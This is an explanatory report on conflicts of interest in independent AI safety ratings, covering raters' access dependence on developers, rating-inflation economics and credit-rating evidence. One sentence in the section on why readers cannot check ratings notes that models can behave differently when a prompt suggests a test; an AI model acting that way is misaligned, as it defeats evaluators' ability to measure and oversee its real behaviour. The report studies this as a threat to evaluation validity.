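# Incentive problems in independent public ratings of AI model safety

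## Who rates AI model safety, and what raters need from developers

An AI safety rating is a published judgement on how safe an AI model is, or on how well its developer, the company that built it, manages the risks. The models are mostly general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The risks range from giving a teenager harmful advice to helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Developers test their models before release and usually describe the tests in a public document called a system card. But developers also want to sell their models, so parents, corporate buyers, insurers and governments have reason to want a second opinion.

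A rater is any body that supplies a safety rating, whether as a score, grade, rank or written verdict. Some raters use only public documents or an ordinary user account. Raters that themselves test models or examine a developer's internal evidence are called evaluators. Many raters need something from the companies they judge, which gives them a reason to keep those companies happy. It is hard to establish how much this biases the ratings, partly because people mean quite different things when they call a model "tested" or "audited".

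### Test results, ratings, audits and certificates

A test result is a measurement, such as the finding that a model gave forbidden answers to 3 out of 1,000 prompts. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the international standards organisation ISO, describes testing as determining one or more characteristics of a product. AI models are usually tested with evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model.

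A rating adds a judgement about whether a measured result, such as 3 violations in 1,000 responses, is good. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes how AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, produces its ratings. Software sends the chatbot a set of prompts and records the responses. Specialised AI models then decide which responses violate a written standard, and the percentage of violations is converted to a grade on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. The grades are generally relative to the safety of two accessible systems, so a "Good" compares a chatbot with those two and does not measure harm in the world. People choose the prompts, the standard and the comparison systems, so pressure on a rater can affect the grade through any of those choices without anyone falsifying a number.

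An audit covers more than a model's answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. For the most advanced AI, they also require deep, secure access to non-public information. They wrote that AI auditing by this definition did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several of them work for evaluators and would gain from more auditing, which is a reason for caution about their call for it but hardly affects their description of how little exists.

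ISO defines a certificate as written assurance from an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. A certifier therefore needs requirements to check against, and AI safety has few of them. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes that the lack of technical standards makes outside assessors' results difficult to compare.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has declined to certify them as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff called the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had already written that its tests were not comprehensive and that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". It gave its feedback without warranty and left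 responsibility for release with the developer.

Both statements predate the institute's change of name in February 2025. Testing has improved since, but the obstacles remain. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both submit models to the institute for testing, object to the British and American government testers using different methods. Developers also have no government seal of safety to advertise.

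### Six kinds of rater

Raters differ mainly in how much access they have to developers. Some use only information available to outsiders. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), experts worked from public material and companies' survey answers, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit known to parents for its film and game ratings, rates AI products on a scale from "minimal risk" to "unacceptable", according to the broadcaster KRDO. By contrast, METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, has read unpublished safety documents from inside Anthropic. Government testers also get early access to some models, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of their work.

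| Type of rater | Current example | What it publishes | Who pays | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | AILuminate, from MLCommons | Safety grades, overall and for each type of hazard | Sponsors and other funders of MLCommons, a non-profit | A model it can send prompts to |
| Safety index | AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute | Grades and ranks for companies | The institute, a non-profit | Public documents and answers to a survey |
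| Consumer review site | Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media | Risk ratings of products that children use | Philanthropists and companies, some of them developers | The product as the public gets it |
| Non-profit evaluator | METR | Reports on single models and reviews of developers' risk reports | Mainly donors | Early models, internal documents, permission to publish |
| Consultancy | Faculty, which tested safeguards with the AI Safety Institute | Findings that it or its client chooses to release | The client | Model access that varies with the job |
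| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | Selected results and reports on trends | Taxpayers, about £66 million a year | Early models, versions without safeguards, staff time |

The types of rater overlap, and so do their jobs. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a developer's own tests, approaching the same question with different methods, and supplying expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks. Supplying staff is closer to contract work than to independent judgement, but an evaluator can do it for a company whose safety claims it also checks. According to the Forum, the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the work should go.

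### Four channels of dependence

Access creates an incentive problem peculiar to this field. Access dependence is a rater's need for models, data or permission that the rated firm (in any market, the company whose product the rater judges) can refuse next time. Most evaluators get black-box access, an ordinary connection through which they see what goes into the model and what comes out. Brundage and colleagues distinguish this from gray-box access, which gives a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written-out reasoning, and from white-box access, which also includes the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

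The UK's AI Security Institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and talk with the company's own testers before and during the work, and it wants a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions. The institute estimates that light automated testing, including quality checks and a report, takes one to two weeks, and that its deepest tests take several weeks. Brundage and colleagues report, partly from their own experience, that testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days.

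Developers mostly take part in evaluations voluntarily, under confidential contracts that they negotiate with each evaluator. METR has described restrictions on what it may see and publish. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may later want access to the developer's next model, and both sides know this. Raters who work from outside have more freedom, but a company can still leave a survey blank, cap the number of queries per account, or forbid in its terms of use the probing that a security test requires.

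Raters are funded through fees, sponsorship, donations and free computing. An arrangement in which the rated firm pays for its own rating is called issuer-pays, a term from the bond market, while one in which the rating's users pay is called user-pays. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators are funded mostly by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Among leaderboard operators, MLCommons lists sponsors and invites further funding in *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Free computing matters as well as cash because thorough tests need so much computing power, and evaluators have a fraction of what developers have.

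Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compared governments, companies and third parties as developers of tests. They worried about companies that assess themselves, but they also pointed out that an outside evaluator that needs steady business from AI companies could have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Even if a firm doesn't pay for its rating, the rater has something to lose if it sells that firm ancillary services, such as consulting. Large consultancies have such business with developers, as Accenture has with Anthropic.

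Referral income is money a rater earns when a reader or client buys a product it has recommended. A review site typically earns a commission on sales through its links, and an adviser can receive a payment from the supplier whose software the client buys. Unlike a fee, referral income depends on what the rater recommends, so even a rater with no contract to protect earns more by steering readers towards whoever pays the highest commission.

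The last channel is staff, because people who can test advanced AI models are scarce and developers want to hire them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced AI. In a field that small, an evaluator may well be judging a former colleague's work or a future employer's product. People who move from developers to evaluators also bring knowledge that evaluators badly need, so Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods between jobs instead of a ban.

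A rater can be financially independent of developers and still depend on them in other ways. The UK institute is funded by the state, and its staff have described third-party evaluators as often free of conflicts of interest. That description is reasonable as far as money is concerned. But the institute is not a regulator, and only developers can provide almost everything on its own list of needs.

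### Conflict of interest and bias

A rater has a conflict of interest when it has an interest that could pull its judgement away from the evidence. It is biased if its judgement does move systematically in one direction. A rater with a conflict of interest may still avoid bias because it has strict rules or values its reputation more than any one client. Bias can also come from a poor method or a fixed opinion, even when no payment is involved. A conflict of interest can favour harsh ratings as well as lenient ones, since a rater whose donors fear AI has some reason to find danger.

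Common Sense Media's ratings of AI products for children show that knowing a rater's funders and its grades is not enough to tell whether the funding influenced the grades. Common Sense Media lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute, and states that the institute alone is responsible for its standards and evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* sets the funders beside the organisation's ratings, which were "moderate risk" for Claude, "high risk" for ChatGPT-5 and "unacceptable risk" for xAI's Grok. xAI is not a listed funder, which could suggest bias. But OpenAI's product got the same grade as Google's product for schools, although Google is not a listed funder either, and Grok may simply be worse for children.

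Some ties are closer than donations. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that it and OpenAI would jointly support a California ballot measure on children's AI safety, in place of two competing proposals. This makes a rater and a firm it rates political allies on that measure. The conflict is worth disclosing, but it does not establish whether any grade changed. That would require knowing what grade the same people would have given the same product without the tie.

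### Why readers cannot easily check

Readers can't easily check a safety rating against their own experience, as they can with most reviews, such as those of restaurants. A safety rating mostly concerns events that the individual reader will never see, and ordinary use of the model reveals very little about them.

If a model does something seriously dangerous in one conversation out of a million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a million, a reviewer would need to check about three million randomly chosen conversations and find no failures, which no parent or purchasing department will do. (If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is roughly 3/p.)

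Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under normal use, but that safety performance fell in every model tested when prompts were designed to break the safeguards. A good grade can therefore be accurate for the test conditions and still mislead a reader who has other conditions in mind. The problem is worse for dangerous abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests establish only a lower bound: if testers get a model to do something harmful, it can do at least that much, but if they fail, a more skilled or better-funded group might succeed.

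Readers also can't rerun all the tests, because raters keep some of them secret. A model that has seen the questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The AI Safety Institute likewise kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But secrecy also shields careless or compliant raters from scrutiny, so readers have to trust whoever ran the test.

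Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the product changes. Developers update models, sometimes in the middle of an evaluation, and may quietly serve a weaker version when demand is high. Fowler (2026), in *Our first priorities*, describes Common Sense Media's evaluators going back to apps they had already assessed for this reason. Models can also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats as a threat to the validity of results. A reader who sees a rated model misbehave therefore cannot easily tell whether the rater was lenient, the model changed, or the test never resembled real use.

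### What kinds of evidence there are

Much of the evidence on biased ratings comes from older markets, because there is no record of true safety to check AI ratings against. Economic theory can show when leniency is profitable, given assumptions about what a rater earns from a client and what it loses when readers notice the leniency, but it cannot supply those amounts. Data on credit ratings come closer to supplying them, because economists can compare grades with whether bonds eventually defaulted, under different payment arrangements. However, firms that pay for a rating may differ in other ways from firms that do not, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret.

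Experiments avoid that problem by assigning auditors to payment arrangements at random. They provide the best evidence on cause, but few exist. Brundage and colleagues, reviewing alternatives to payment by the audited company, found little empirical work and recommended no particular payment model. Each experiment also covers one trade in one place, so its result may not apply elsewhere. Case records from antivirus testing, VPN reviews and privacy seals show how ratings go wrong in practice, including the specific contract or commission involved, but a collection of known failures does not show how common failure is.

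Evidence from AI ratings themselves is the most directly relevant to the question and the hardest to interpret. Leaderboard data, published indexes, evaluators' accounts of their access, and funding disclosures can show that a rater depends on a developer, and occasionally that a developer removed something from a report. They seldom show what the rater would have written if it had needed nothing from the developer.

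## Economic theory: when a rater gains by being lenient

Economists have mostly studied lenient ratings in the bond market. A company that wants to borrow (the issuer) asks an agency such as Moody's to grade the risk that it will fail to repay. Investors used to pay for these grades by subscription. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging issuers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors read the rating books without paying (Jeon and Lovo, 2013, *Credit Rating Industry*). Much of the theory dates from after 2007, when thousands of securities with top grades turned out to be bad.

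A rating agency that reaches an unwelcome conclusion must weigh what it would lose by publishing it against what it would lose if it were caught publishing a milder one. An AI evaluator faces the same choice, although it often risks losing access rather than a fee.

### The price of a harsh verdict

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is unsafe. A harsh verdict adds q to its chance of losing access to the developer's next model, and that access is worth V. A softened verdict avoids this risk, but with probability p someone exposes the softening, and the evaluator loses reputation worth R. On these terms, softening pays if

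qV > pR.

Suppose that q = 0.1, V = 100 and R = 150. The harsh verdict then has an expected loss of 10. Softening it has an expected loss of 7.5 if the chance of exposure is 5 per cent and 15 if the chance is 10 per cent, so the evaluator gains by softening only in the first case. The break-even chance of exposure is p = qV/R, or about 6.7 per cent. Below that, the evaluator gains by softening even though exposure would hurt it more than losing access would.

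The evaluator has an incentive to be lenient if it believes that a harsh report makes the next invitation less likely, even if the developer never threatens it. The evaluator can soften a report without lying. Moving a worrying result from the summary to an appendix is much harder to expose than changing a number, so p is lower for small adjustments, and one should expect to see those.

People also dislike publishing what they don't believe. If that dislike is worth more than 2.5 in the first example, the evaluator stays honest even at a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

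### Fees and trusting readers

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rating agency that earns a fee from the issuer of an investment. The investment is good or bad with equal probability, and only a bad one can default (fail to repay). The agency announces its fee, receives a private signal of the investment's quality, which is right more often than not, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an honest agency earns nothing from an investment it thinks is bad.

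If the agency calls such an investment good, investors can catch the agency only after a default. They then ignore its ratings, and it loses its future profits. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can then tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, which they admit is "somewhat extreme".

The agency therefore inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance that its bad signal is correct, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the agency's future profits. If these are 0.9, 0.2 and 50, the expected penalty is 9, so the agency is honest at a fee of 8 and inflates at a fee of 10.

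How much an issuer will pay for a rating depends on who reads it. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore a "good" that every product would get, while trusting investors take the rating at face value. The more trusting investors there are, the more an inflated rating is worth to the issuer and the more the agency can charge. Bolton and colleagues expect more rating inflation in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer. A more accurate rating method could increase or reduce inflation, because it makes a good rating more valuable to trusting investors but also makes an inflated one more likely to end in a default.

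When the agency inflates its ratings, trusting investors buy too much and sophisticated investors stay away. The market as a whole does worse than it would with no ratings.

Trusting investors may have sensible reasons not to question a rating. Bolton and colleagues have in mind fund managers whose pay barely depends on how the investment turns out, or whose rules require them to hold highly rated assets. A purchasing department that needs a safety rating on file before it can buy a chatbot is in much the same position. A parent looking at a risk label may not have time to find out who paid for it.

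### When reputation is enough

Rating agencies usually answer that leniency would ruin their reputation. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defence in a model where an agency repeatedly rates new products. Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, sets out the model's main assumptions. The agency earns money from rating complex products and from other work, such as rating ordinary bonds. Investors don't know whether the agency is the kind that always behaves honestly, and its reputation is their estimate of the probability that it is. In the basic version, bad products always default and good ones never do, so a default exposes an inflated rating. An agency whose reputation falls to zero loses its income from both sources.

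Mathis and colleagues found that reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates ratings with certainty. Inflating ratings is most profitable when the agency has a good reputation, because investors believe what it publishes. The agency can therefore go through cycles of building trust with accurate ratings and then exploiting it with inflated ones. A rater's good record isn't much protection if it now earns most of its money from one kind of difficult product.

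Elamin objected to the assumption that a rater disgraced in one market also loses its income in another. After the crisis, Moody's lost much of its revenue from structured finance (securities built from pools of loans), but its other rating revenue only dipped and was growing again from 2008. If customers judge each line of business separately, a rater's other income isn't at risk and so doesn't deter lenient ratings. A large consultancy could likewise be caught publishing a lenient safety rating and still keep its contracts for installing software.

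Elamin also argued that honesty in these models comes from the possibility of checking the rating, and that reputation itself adds little. In Elamin's own model, if nobody ever verifies a rating, there is no stable outcome in which the agency reveals all it knows, however much it cares about the future. If each rating has some chance of being verified, an honest outcome exists provided the agency is patient enough. The chance of verification has to be above a threshold that depends on the agency's patience, and a very impatient agency won't be honest even if verification is certain.

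This would explain why agencies rated ordinary bonds fairly well and pooled loans poorly. A company that sells bonds publishes accounts, which outside analysts can use to check its rating. The prospectuses for pooled loans often contained little about the loans themselves. A safety report that relies on a developer's unpublished documents is more like a pooled-loan rating, because readers can't easily check it.

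In Cole and Cooley's model (*Rating Agencies*, 2014), reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even when issuers pay for them. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether issuer payment leads to leniency. Elamin's point about verification is more useful for AI, because we can find out whether outsiders are able to check a rating, but we mostly have to guess how much a rater cares about its reputation.

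A rater can also have more than one reputation. In Frenkel's *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015), an agency wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. If there are few issuers, it may inflate ratings to build its reputation for leniency. Even wanting to look credible doesn't always make a rater accurate. A VoxEU column argues that worrying about reputation differs from worrying about reliable ratings. For instance, a rater can protect its reputation by agreeing with what everybody already believes.

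### Rating shopping with honest raters

Published ratings can be too favourable even if every rater is honest, because a client can obtain several ratings, or several scores, and publish only the best. This is called rating shopping. The way agencies charge makes it easy. Jeon and Lovo quote testimony to the US Congress that an agency receives one fee for advising the client on the likely result and another for delivering the rating, so a disappointed client can pay only the first.

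Skreta and Veldkamp asked in 2009 why ratings shopping had become a problem only recently, when issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They traced the change to the growing complexity of the products. Honest agencies give a simple bond nearly the same grade, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. Agencies disagree more about a complex product, so the most favourable of their honest ratings is further above the truth. Investors who don't allow for the issuer's selection then pay too much.

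The bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer obtains N scores for equally safe versions of a model, and each score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error. With two scores, the better one is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the true score. The table also shows the result for a model with a true score of 70 when the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points.

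| Scores obtained | Expected best, in standard deviations above the truth | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 74.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts. The gain also greatly affects rankings. If one developer publishes the best of ten scores and an equally good rival publishes its only score, the first will rank higher ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest. Private testing on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, raises this problem.

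When scores share errors, they differ less by chance, so choosing the highest one introduces less bias. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the bias compared with independent errors. If the versions differ in safety, part of the winner's lead is real, provided the developer releases the version that won. A reader who knew N and the size of the errors could correct for the selection, but a developer that publishes one score usually doesn't need to mention the others.

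### Why more raters can make ratings worse

Bolton and colleagues found that competition between raters can hurt buyers, although competition normally helps them. In their model, two honest agencies produce a worse result than one, because the issuer can buy the good rating and leave the bad one unpublished. If each agency is right nine times in ten, a bad product has a 10 per cent chance of a good rating from one agency, a 19 per cent chance of at least one from two, and a 41 per cent chance of at least one from five.

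Competition also has two opposing effects on the incentive to inflate. A second rating adds less information than the first, so competing agencies can't charge as much for it, which makes inflation less tempting. But they also have smaller future profits to lose. When Bolton and colleagues extended the model to two periods, these effects cancelled out, so inflation was profitable under the same condition with one agency or two. The single agency always gave the better result.

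The finding has limits. Two honest agencies still do better than one that inflates its ratings, and the model's assumptions together require more than half of investors to be trusting. The argument is therefore weak for a rating read mainly by specialists, but much stronger for a label aimed at the general public.

Much also depends on who decides what gets published. Bolton and colleagues show that if issuers had to buy ratings from both agencies, ratings shopping would stop and investors would have the best information available. In an earlier model by Lizzeri, which Elamin summarises, certifiers commit in advance to a rule on what they will disclose, and competition between them leads to full disclosure. Data from bond and insurance ratings are mixed on the effect of competition. Grades became looser after one new agency arrived, but another new agency gave stricter grades.

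A developer that can choose among many evaluators can more easily deny access to a critical one, which raises q. Having more developers would have the opposite effect, because an evaluator with many models to test loses less if one developer refuses access.

Law can make the problem worse. Jeon and Lovo describe the view that agencies sell "regulatory licenses", meaning that if rules favour investors who hold highly rated bonds, issuers will pay for a high rating whether or not anyone believes it. Reputation then matters less, and agencies compete by being lax. A rule that required an AI safety certificate without checking the certifiers could have the same effect.

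### Commissions to advisers

Referral income needs a different model. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B. The adviser has private information about which suits the customer and earns a commission on the one that the customer buys. The adviser also cares about suitability, whether from conscience, fear of a fine or the wish to stay in business. Call the value of a suitable sale over an unsuitable one w, and the commissions f_A and f_B. The adviser recommends A if the probability that A is more suitable is at least

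1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w).

If w is 100 and A pays 20 more than B, the threshold is 0.4, so the adviser recommends A even when B is somewhat more likely to be right. If w is only 25, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the adviser recommends A even when almost 90 per cent sure that B is better.

Only the difference between the commissions biases the advice. Two firms with equal costs pay equal commissions, so the advice is unbiased however large the payments are. A firm with lower costs can afford to pay more and wins more recommendations. Up to a point this is efficient, since its product costs society less to make.

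Disclosure therefore has mixed effects. Customers who see a high commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so firms cut their commissions. The firm with lower costs cuts its commission the most and loses sales. Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that disclosure helps when the adviser cares little about suitability and can do harm when the adviser cares a lot. Disclosure also weakens the adviser's incentive to become better informed. These results assume that customers interpret the disclosure correctly.

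AI reviews differ from Inderst and Ottaviani's model in ways that make the reassuring results less likely to hold. Commissions don't cancel out if a review site earns money on one chatbot's subscriptions and nothing on a free rival. In their main model, the adviser always prefers a sale to no sale, but the right safety advice may be to use none of the products, which earns no commission. They also study which product suits a particular customer, whereas an unsafe AI model can be worse for everyone, including people who never bought it.

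### Which assumptions fit AI safety

The closest match between the credit-rating models and AI safety is the small number of clients. Bolton and colleagues find that an agency is more prone to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it more business, and only a handful of developers build the most advanced models. An evaluator could also plausibly gain the private reputation for leniency that Frenkel describes where the same few companies deal with the same few evaluators. But good evaluators are scarce too. A developer that drops a respected one may struggle to replace it, and outsiders may ask why it was dropped. Both risks keep q down.

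Failures are likely to come late, which weakens the penalty for leniency. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a 10 per cent risk of exposure stayed honest because softening had an expected cost of 15. Suppose exposure comes five years later and the evaluator discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. The loss of 150 is then worth only about 93 today, so the expected cost of softening falls to 9.3 and softening pays again. A small organisation that isn't sure of existing in five years will discount the future even more heavily.

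Blame is also hard to assign. A rater loses its reputation over a lenient verdict only if the danger materialises, someone traces the harm to the model, and someone shows that the rater had reason to know. If each of these has a 40 per cent chance given the one before, the chance of exposure is 6.4 per cent, just below the break-even point in the example. Elamin cites a similar difficulty with securities built from subprime mortgages, where it is very hard to tell a bad rating from bad luck.

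Some failures are much easier to catch than others. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, so a rater that overlooks such advice could be contradicted within days. Bolton and colleagues leave out unsolicited ratings, which are rare in the bond market, but a chatbot's developer can't stop every outsider from testing it and publishing the result. In theory, then, leniency is more of a concern in ratings of dangerous abilities or internal safeguards, where the evidence comes through the developer.

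The credit agencies' fee model fits AI less well, because an evaluator with a fixed contract is paid whatever it finds. Bolton and colleagues show that payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, though it doesn't stop issuers from shopping for ratings and may leave the agency with little reason to do careful work. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee can still have a reason to be lenient, since being paid for this year's test doesn't guarantee access to next year's model.

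The models fit donor-funded raters least well. Mathis and colleagues' reasoning implies that income from donors should help keep a rater honest, but only if the donors would notice leniency and withdraw their money. Some donors may care more about the rater's influence inside the developers, which again depends on access. Others may be worried about AI and prefer alarming reports. A rater with such donors gains by exaggerating the dangers if the donors' approval is worth more to it than the risk of being caught. Bolton and colleagues' model does not include a funder who wants harsh ratings.

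## Statistical studies of credit ratings

Economists have measured leniency mostly in bond ratings, because agencies have issued many of them and a later default can show that a high rating was wrong.

The agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters into three steps, called notches, so A is one notch above A−. Grades of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and some pension funds and insurers are not allowed to hold anything lower. Firms have good reason to want a better grade because it lets them borrow more cheaply.

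A simple correlation between fees and grades cannot show bias, because large, stable firms pay agencies more and also default less, so their high grades may be deserved. A study must compare the grade with something else, such as another agency's grade for the same bond, the bond's market price, the agency's own calculations or the eventual defaults. Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from the choice of comparison.

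### When issuers began to pay

John Moody published the first ratings of company securities in a 1909 book (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023, *The Value of Ratings*). In 1970 Moody's switched from charging the users of its ratings to charging issuers, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. By 2008 S&P was charging companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value for most transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, the fee on a $500 million bond was $212,500.

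For four years, Moody's charged issuers for bond ratings and S&P did not. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

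This design is strong because anything that made bonds in general safer or riskier in those years should have moved both agencies' grades, so it can't explain why the gap closed. S&P also raised its grades only where the conflict of interest was greater, because the bonds were likely to bring in higher fees or their issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

The comparison's main weakness is that it measures generosity, not accuracy, so it can't rule out that S&P's old grades were too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and finds that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and sooner, relative to those of agencies that still charged investors. The paper's proposed explanation is that issuers that pay have a contract with the agency and tell it things the public doesn't know.

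Both findings can be true. An agency could learn more about its clients and so rank them more accurately, while also giving some of them slightly higher grades than they deserve. The increase was concentrated among high-fee and weaker bonds, which looks like favouritism, but weaker firms may also have the most to gain from showing an agency their private figures. The switch of the 1970s therefore shows that payment by issuers raised grades, but not how much of the rise was unwarranted.

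### Fitch and the effect of competition

For most of the twentieth century, Moody's and S&P dominated credit rating. Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, then grew quickly through mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses data from 1995 to 2006 to test whether Moody's and S&P's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch gained more market share.

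When Fitch's share of an industry's ratings was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the grades of firms in that industry were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five. Comparing each firm only with itself over time, and adjusting for its accounts, reduced the effect to about one firm in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in seventeen. These changes are small, but the grades also became less informative. One version of the analysis compared three-year default rates on either side of the investment-grade line. Where Fitch had a low share, the rate below the line was 7.7 times the rate above it, but where Fitch had a high share, it was only 2.2 times.

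The obvious objection is that Fitch didn't choose its industries at random and may have grown where ratings were rising anyway or where firms were hard to judge. Becker and Milbourn tested several versions of this objection. They found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. In industries where ratings had become worse at predicting default, accounting figures still predicted it as well as before, which counts against those firms being harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share, to remove the influence of later events. These tests are not equivalent to random assignment, and the finding remains disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it with its own controls for Fitch's non-random growth.

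Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation here. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a rating it dislikes. Becker and Milbourn think the more likely cause is that competition reduced the future profits a good reputation would bring.

They don't claim that competition always has this effect. One study found that insurance ratings became more informative when S&P began competing with a single incumbent. Other economists found that competition improved stock analysts' forecasts. Those analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their research, and they learn within months whether they were right, whereas a full test of a bond's rating may take ten or twenty years.

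### Structured debt before 2008

The effects are modest in ordinary corporate bonds but were much larger in structured debt. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds divided into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can be safe even if many of the underlying loans are not. The rating agency must decide how large the top tranche can be and still deserve AAA.

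*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three big rating agencies, including results from the agency's own computer model. The model simulates defaults in the pool and estimates the pool's loss in a very severe scenario. If that loss is 37 per cent of the pool, the remaining 63 per cent can be rated AAA. Griffin and Tang could compare the AAA share implied by the model with the share the agency granted.

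In their 2009 draft, 63.4 per cent of the average CDO qualified for AAA under the model, but the agency rated 75.5 per cent AAA. It adjusted the AAA share upwards for 84 per cent of CDOs, and adjusted the weakest ones most. In the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, 42.6 per cent qualified, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. It added almost nothing in the top fifth. As a result, the AAA tranches of very different CDOs ended up similar in size.

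Adjusting a model isn't improper in itself, and the agencies had always said that they also considered factors such as insurance and the manager's experience. But those factors explained hardly any of the adjustments. If the adjustments had reflected good judgement, the CDOs that received large ones should have held up at least as well as the others. Instead, the agencies had downgraded them more by July 2009.

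Griffin and Tang also found that 91.2 per cent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met the agency's default standard for AA but not for AAA. After correcting for both problems, they found that the average AAA tranche had only enough support for a BBB rating.

The study covers only one unnamed agency, and some factor that Griffin and Tang couldn't observe might have justified the adjustments, although the later downgrades make this less plausible. More importantly for the question of incentives, issuers paid for all the ratings. The paper shows that the agency was too generous, but it can't show that fees were the reason without a comparison group of CDOs that had a different payer.

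*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of the same agency, one that rated new CDOs and one that monitored existing ones. The two had different financial incentives. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions, and the CDOs that benefited most were more likely to be downgraded later. Since both departments belonged to the same firm, general incompetence is a poor explanation for the gap. A comparison across types of bond in the *Review of Finance* similarly found that agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to whichever type earned them the most money.

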